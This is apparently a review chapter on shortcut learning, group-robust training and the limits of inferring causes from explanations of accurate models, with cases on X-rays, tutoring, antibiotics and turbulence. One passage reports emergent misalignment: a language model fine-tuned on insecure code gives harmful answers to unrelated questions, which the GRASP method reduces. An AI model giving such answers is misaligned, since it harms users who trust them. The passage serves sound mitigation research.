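When the comparisons always agree, the training labels contain no information about what the second integer means, so the model can't learn how to use it. The failure with uncorrelated comparisons is more surprising. Hase and Bansal suggest that a person would read the two numbers as an instruction, while the model processed them as two more integers at the end of a sequence.

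Even the richer explanations worked only if they contained information that the model couldn't easily infer and applied to several examples. The system also needed a simple way to match explanations to new examples. Without the code at the start of the sequence, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. On three real language data sets, explanations brought no statistically significant improvement.

Current language models are much better at following written instructions, and Hase and Bansal expected that models would learn to interpret explanations with more pretraining. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how current models respond to a prompt. It is better evidence that a model can't learn what an explanation means from labels from biased data.

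### Working without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and retraining the last layer requires group labels for at least a small set. Often nobody has recorded which examples contain the shortcut, or even knows that it exists. Many methods therefore infer the groups from a first model's errors. If that model relies on the background, the birds it misclassifies will mostly be those on a background unusual for their class.

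Automatic feature reweighting does this when it retrains the last layer. It gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp) / (number of examples in its class),

where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues found that this method works mainly because it balances the groups indirectly. A high loss can also have other causes, such as a wrong label, and Waterbirds contains some of those.

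These methods have less information to use when the shortcut holds for every training example. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested LfF, which uses a second network to find difficult examples. When the background matched the bird in 95% of the training photographs, worst-group accuracy was 79.1% with LfF and 64.9% with ordinary training. When the background always matched, it was 61.5% with LfF and 46.4% with ordinary training.

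Many methods also use group labels indirectly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes JTT and retraining on balanced data as methods that need group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every model it compared, including models designed to work without group labels. A user without these labels couldn't select a model this way, so published results can overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

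Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under more realistic conditions, with few images and very strong shortcuts in both the training and validation data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and training a new last layer. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. It generates altered images that change the model's decision and adds them to the training data, and it was the only one of the five that didn't need group labels.

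The other methods did worse partly because the validation data contained so few examples from small groups that choosing good settings was unreliable. The team also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering heat maps, but this worked poorly for complex shortcuts and very small groups. The comparison favours CFKD because Bender helped to develop it, and because the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start, as is usual.

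CFKD uses explanations to change the training data. Similarly, Dembinsky and colleagues' most successful method uses a mask to produce images that show only the garment. Both studies therefore suggest that using knowledge about relevant features to change the data is more effective than using it only to constrain an explanation.

### Features a model should keep

Forbidding a model from using a feature can reduce its accuracy even if the feature doesn't predict the target by itself. In the two-feature classifier with a suppressor, removing the suppressor x₂ reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%. A mask over x₂ would push the model towards this lower accuracy. Because masks can be wrong, Ross and colleagues prefer a weaker penalty to a complete ban, which would limit the loss of accuracy here.

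Worst-group training doesn't have this problem here. Dividing the examples by class and by whether x₂ is positive gives four equally large groups, because x₂ is independent of the class. The classifier that uses x₂ is 96.9% accurate in every group. Without x₂, accuracy falls to about 74% in the two groups where the noise tends to push x₁ towards the wrong class. Training for the worst group therefore favours using the suppressor, x₂. Balancing the data removes an association between a feature and the target, but the model can still use the feature to cancel noise.

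Similarly, a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a shortcut. Every training example contains both insecure code and signs of a malicious author, so the model learns both. Earlier methods remove the unwanted trait from the model's activations, but this can also remove information the model needs for its task.

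Their method, GRASP, tries to prevent new reliance on the trait without deleting what the model already knows. It first fine-tunes the model normally and records the change to each weight matrix. It then finds the largest component of that change, which has the form uvᵀ: it detects one pattern v in a layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. Finally, it starts again from the original model and removes this component from every gradient G:

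G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the component G contains. The model can still learn the task in other ways, and its original weights keep whatever they contained along this component.

In a model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and the model kept 98% of the coding performance it had after ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold. Training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers to unrelated political questions to the right, and GRASP reduced that shift by more than half.

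GRASP doesn't require labels for the trait, but it assumes that the trait produces a much larger and more uniform change than the task does. Every nonzero change has a largest component, and for a narrow task that component could reflect the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

*UNMASK* (2026) makes this kind of inspection easier for text classifiers. A language model writes possible shortcuts as logical rules, and the method tests whether the classifier relies on each one before trying to correct that reliance. The test can confirm that the classifier relies on a word or phrase, but whether it is a shortcut depends on where people will use the classifier.

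## What an explanation of an accurate model says about the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts. They train an accurate model, use a faithful explanation to find the features it relies on, and infer that these features matter in nature.

This inference can fail badly. Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring improves maths grades. Half of its students struggle with maths. Of these, 80% receive tutoring, compared with 20% of the others. Grades follow the formula

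grade = 12 + tutoring − 4 × struggling + noise,

where tutoring and struggling are each 0 or 1, and the noise averages zero. Tutoring therefore raises a student's grade by one point. But the school's records don't include who was struggling. In these records, the average grade is 9.8 with tutoring and 11.2 without it. The best possible model predicts exactly these averages, and a faithful explanation correctly reports that tutoring changes the prediction by −1.4 points. A school that took this for the effect of tutoring might cancel a programme that works.

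In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that researchers can't validly infer a phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, from an explanation of a model, even if the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Researchers check accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check tests the phenomenon's structure, so doing better on either can't establish that the model works the way the phenomenon does. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as independent theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments.

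### Markers, posture and a perfect model

Oh and Jin support their argument with three cases. The case of the COVID-19 networks that relied on the markers in X-rays is the easiest to detect, because the networks performed worse at new hospitals. Oh and Jin point out that nothing in the saliency maps showed that the markers were spurious, so researchers needed outside knowledge to recognise this.

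A spurious feature can also predict the disease everywhere. Suppose that at every hospital, sick patients always lie down for their X-ray and healthy ones always stand. A network that detects posture and a network that detects signs of disease in the lungs then make the same predictions for every patient, so no test on ordinary patients can distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient standing would distinguish them, but the data contains none. Researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or look for a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Both options require some knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals work.

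This is correct about accuracy, but a faithful explanation would distinguish the two networks by highlighting the lungs for one and the posture for the other. A radiologist could then reject the network that detects posture. Oh and Jin count the radiologist's knowledge as outside evidence, so the example is consistent with their conclusion. Still, the explanation shows the radiologist which feature each network uses, which accuracy tests could not do.

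The case also requires a perfect match between posture and disease. If 100 of 10,000 patients had the unusual posture for their condition, the two networks would give different answers for those 100, and the network that detects posture would be wrong about all of them if the signs in the lungs were reliable. Real associations are usually imperfect, like the one between shoulder position and disease in the COVID-19 images. But the posture network's overall accuracy would still be 99%, so no one would examine these patients separately unless they already suspected posture.

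The last case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Oh and Jin argue that two such models could compute the same function through different internal steps, and that only one might match the steps in nature. For example, suppose a patient swallows doses x₁ and x₂ of two drugs, and a fraction x₃ of each reaches the blood. One model adds the doses and then multiplies by the fraction, while the other multiplies first:

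(x₁ + x₂)x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

The two models' outputs are always equal, so they don't show whether the drugs mix before or after the body absorbs them. A scientist with a faithful description of the right model's steps would believe something true, but only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks.

The argument is convincing for explanations of a network's internal steps, but weaker for feature attributions such as Shapley values and permutation importance. These depend only on the function a model computes, so they are the same for both models. The order of the steps has no bearing on whether the amount in the blood depends on x₃. If the function is correct for every combination of doses and fractions that someone could bring about, then x₃ does affect the amount.

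### Models that predict the effects of interventions

A model can be correct on every input in two different senses. It may predict the average outcome among cases where the features happen to have certain values, or the average outcome if somebody set the features to those values:

f(x) = E[Y ∣ X = x] or f(x) = E[Y ∣ do(X = x)].

The school's model is correct only in the observational sense. It predicts an average grade of 9.8 with tutoring and 11.2 without it, but if the school ran an experiment that gave tutoring to randomly chosen students, the averages would be 11 with tutoring and 10 without it.

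If a model correctly predicts the average outcome under interventions on all its features, its reliance on a feature implies that the feature has a causal effect on the outcome. Suppose the model's output differs between inputs x and x′, which differ only in feature j. The average outcome must then also differ between setting the features to x and setting them to x′. Since only feature j has changed, it must affect the outcome.

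A feature can affect the outcome even if an accurate model doesn't use it. In the chain X → M → Y, for example, a model that predicts Y from M alone can be correct under every intervention on X and M together. An explanation of such a model can identify direct effects, but it can miss features such as X that act through other features.

Accuracy under interventions therefore closes part of the gap that Oh and Jin describe. It can establish which inputs have direct effects, but not the mechanism behind them. To find out when the two drugs mix, a researcher would have to intervene on or measure something between the dose and the blood.

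Oh and Jin consider the related reply that researchers could build known causal steps into the model. A faithful explanation would then describe those steps correctly, but only because the researchers had put them there. The network could also carry out each step in a way that doesn't occur in nature.

They classify experiments as outside evidence, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as testing a model's accuracy. Under either definition, accuracy on ordinary records is not enough to show that a feature affects the outcome, but accuracy in experiments can be enough for the features that the experimenters changed. Randomly assigning tutoring, for example, would not test whether struggling with maths lowers grades.

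### Estimating a stated property of the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose starting with a question about the world and then working out whether a model can be used to answer it. They distinguish this from auditing a model, where the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may also matter.

Each part of a traditional scientific model represents something, such as the mass of a planet, but the weights of a neural network generally do not. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat only the network as a whole as a representation, and use statistical theory to determine what it represents. For example, a network trained with squared error approximates E[Y ∣ X], the average target given all the features. Researchers can use it to answer any question whose answer follows from that average and the distribution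 of the data.

They illustrate this with real data on Portuguese students, whose grades range from 0 to 20. An imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how grades in Portuguese and maths are related. A simple linear model gives

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The slope answers her question directly, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91, provided that the relationship really is a straight line. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the slope. Laura can instead average the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade. If m is the best possible model and Xₚ is the Portuguese grade, this gives the right answer because

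E[m(X) ∣ Xₚ] = E[E[Y ∣ X] ∣ Xₚ] = E[Y ∣ Xₚ].

The resulting curve suggests that the two grades are strongly related only when the Portuguese grade is between 8 and 17. Few students had grades outside this range, so the confidence intervals there are wide. The intervals also depend on the assumption that the training method finds the best model on average. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that nobody can test it.

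Laura doesn't need the network, since she could average the students' actual maths grades. The method is more useful when the features are easy to collect but the target is expensive to measure or lies in the future. If a school had both grades for 1,000 students and lacked only the maths grades for 100,000 more, the network could fill them in. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when the researcher can calculate the answer more reliably another way.

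The method reveals associations, and causal conclusions require further assumptions. Suppose the school in the tutoring example now records who is struggling, and trains a perfect model on both features. Two ways of averaging its predictions answer different questions:

| Question | With tutoring | Without tutoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grades do students with and without tutoring get? | 9.8 | 11.2 | −1.4 |
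| What grades would all students get with and without tutoring? | 11 | 10 | +1 |

The school answers the question about actual grades by averaging the predictions separately for students who did and did not receive tutoring. This requires only an accurate model and representative records. To estimate the effect of tutoring, the school sets tutoring to 1 for every student and averages the predictions, then does the same with 0. These two averages are the model's partial dependence on tutoring. Their difference equals the causal effect if the other recorded features account for every common cause of tutoring and grades, and none of them results from tutoring. The school can't verify this from its records, because they wouldn't reveal an unrecorded common cause.

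Partial dependence ignores the correlation between tutoring and struggling. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that such methods are inadequate for scientific inference because they create unrealistic records, but they also accept partial dependence for estimating causal effects under these conditions. The right method depends on the question. Here, partial dependence creates no unrealistic records, because all four combinations of tutoring and struggling occur in the school.

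Their proposal is compatible with the argument of Oh and Jin, who do not count purely predictive regularities as structure. A researcher can learn from an accurate model that two grades are associated without knowing why.

### Possible explanations and reliable predictions

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity, as is commonly thought. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty in a later paper. Link uncertainty is low for a network that detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs, because doctors already know that pneumonia causes them. It would be high for a network that predicts pneumonia from an unfamiliar pattern in the ribs, even if that network were equally accurate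 and easier to understand.

Jensen (2025) reports in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan compares machine learning models to the simplified "toy" models that scientists use. Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, such a model explains how the phenomenon might work (a how-possibly explanation) rather than how it does work (a how-actually explanation).

Oh and Jin accept how-possibly explanations as a use of accurate models, but argue that even these need outside support. The proposed explanation should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or be open to an empirical test. The last condition is easy to meet, since researchers can find some way to test almost any high-scoring feature. Whether an explanation method is useful for generating hypotheses therefore depends on how many of its suggestions survive testing, compared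 with suggestions from other sources.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not people understand how it works. For example, if a network has diagnosed pneumonia correctly in a wide range of patients, a doctor may have good reason to believe its next diagnosis. Oh and Jin agree, but a claim about what causes pneumonia is not one of the network's outputs, so its record of correct diagnoses doesn't justify that claim.

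Durán's idea of reliability is broader than accuracy. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three kinds of evidence he accepts: the technical robustness of the algorithm, its basis in scientific theory or expert assessment, and its acceptance by the relevant communities. Scientific theory is also one of the outside sources that Oh and Jin require for claims about structure. A reliabilist could therefore accept their conclusion, and the two positions differ mainly in which claims they are about.

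Rawal and colleagues recommend their own explanation method for generating hypotheses, but they also warn that a model trained to reproduce a phenomenon may not reproduce its causal mechanisms. All these positions allow a scientist to use an accurate model to make predictions and generate hypotheses, but none treats accuracy on ordinary records as sufficient evidence of a cause.

### A new class of antibiotics

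In the search for new antibiotics, an explanation of a model led to a successful hypothesis. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises the work, which their team published in *Nature*. The team first tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis, and whether they killed three types of human cell. The team then trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds, to predict these results from a compound's structure.

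The team applied the networks to 12,076,365 compounds and kept those with high predicted antibiotic activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and properties suitable for a medicine. This left 3,646 compounds, about one in 3,300.

To explain the predictions, the team looked for the part of each molecule that was responsible for its high score. A search algorithm repeatedly removed atoms and bonds and had the network score what remained. The team uses the term "rationale" for a small part that accounts for much of the score. Compounds that share a rationale may belong to a class of antibiotics that work for the same reason. The team computed rationales for 380 compounds, tested compounds from this group in the laboratory, and chose one rationale that two promising compounds shared.

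The laboratory work added several things that the networks could not provide:

- **Activity.** Both compounds were effective against bacteria resistant to several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). Until then, their activity was only a prediction.
- **Mechanism.** The compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The networks had no data on how compounds act, and Wong and Collins describe them as "mechanism agnostic".
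- **Effect in animals.** One compound reduced MRSA in two types of infection in mice. The networks had learned only from cells in a laboratory.

The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls this method a major advance over the one that found halicin, an earlier antibiotic candidate, because the halicin model "lacked a mechanistic explanation". But a rationale isn't a mechanistic explanation either, because it identifies the part of the molecule behind a prediction, not what that part does to a bacterium. As evidence, the review cites halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics, which shows that the compound is new, not that it is poorly understood.

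The antibiotic search also started with better data than most studies that explain a model. The team added each compound to bacteria and measured the result, so differences in growth were effects of the compounds. A school's records of tutoring lack this advantage. It was still difficult to identify which part of a molecule mattered, since some parts may often occur together. Two active compounds with the same rationale are some evidence that the shared part is responsible. A stronger test would compare molecules that differ only in that part.

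It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed, because the networks had already selected compounds with high predicted activity. Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the work, thought the system may well be more likely than random screening to find new classes. A test of the explanations would compare compounds chosen using rationales with the same number chosen by predicted activity alone.

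### Controlling turbulence

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic about learning from models. They argue that explanations combined with causal reasoning can extract causal mechanisms from neural networks. In a chapter of *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), Mengaldo also stresses that the causal reasoning is essential, warning that without it even stable and reproducible explanations can be plausible but scientifically misleading. Mengaldo adds that researchers often assume their explanations are correct without checking.

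In one example from Vinuesa and colleagues, researchers used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, such as swirling regions of fluid. The researchers then used these structures to define the reward for a control system that learned by trial and error. Vinuesa and colleagues report that this produced a very effective strategy for controlling the flow, for example to reduce drag.

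This is better evidence than an explanation that looks plausible to an expert, because the control system changes the flow and researchers can measure the result. But the strategy could succeed even if SHAP did not find the causes of drag, as long as the structures it identified usually occurred near them. Researchers could test this by training a second control system with a reward based on structures chosen another way, such as by size, and by suppressing individual structures to see how much the drag changes.
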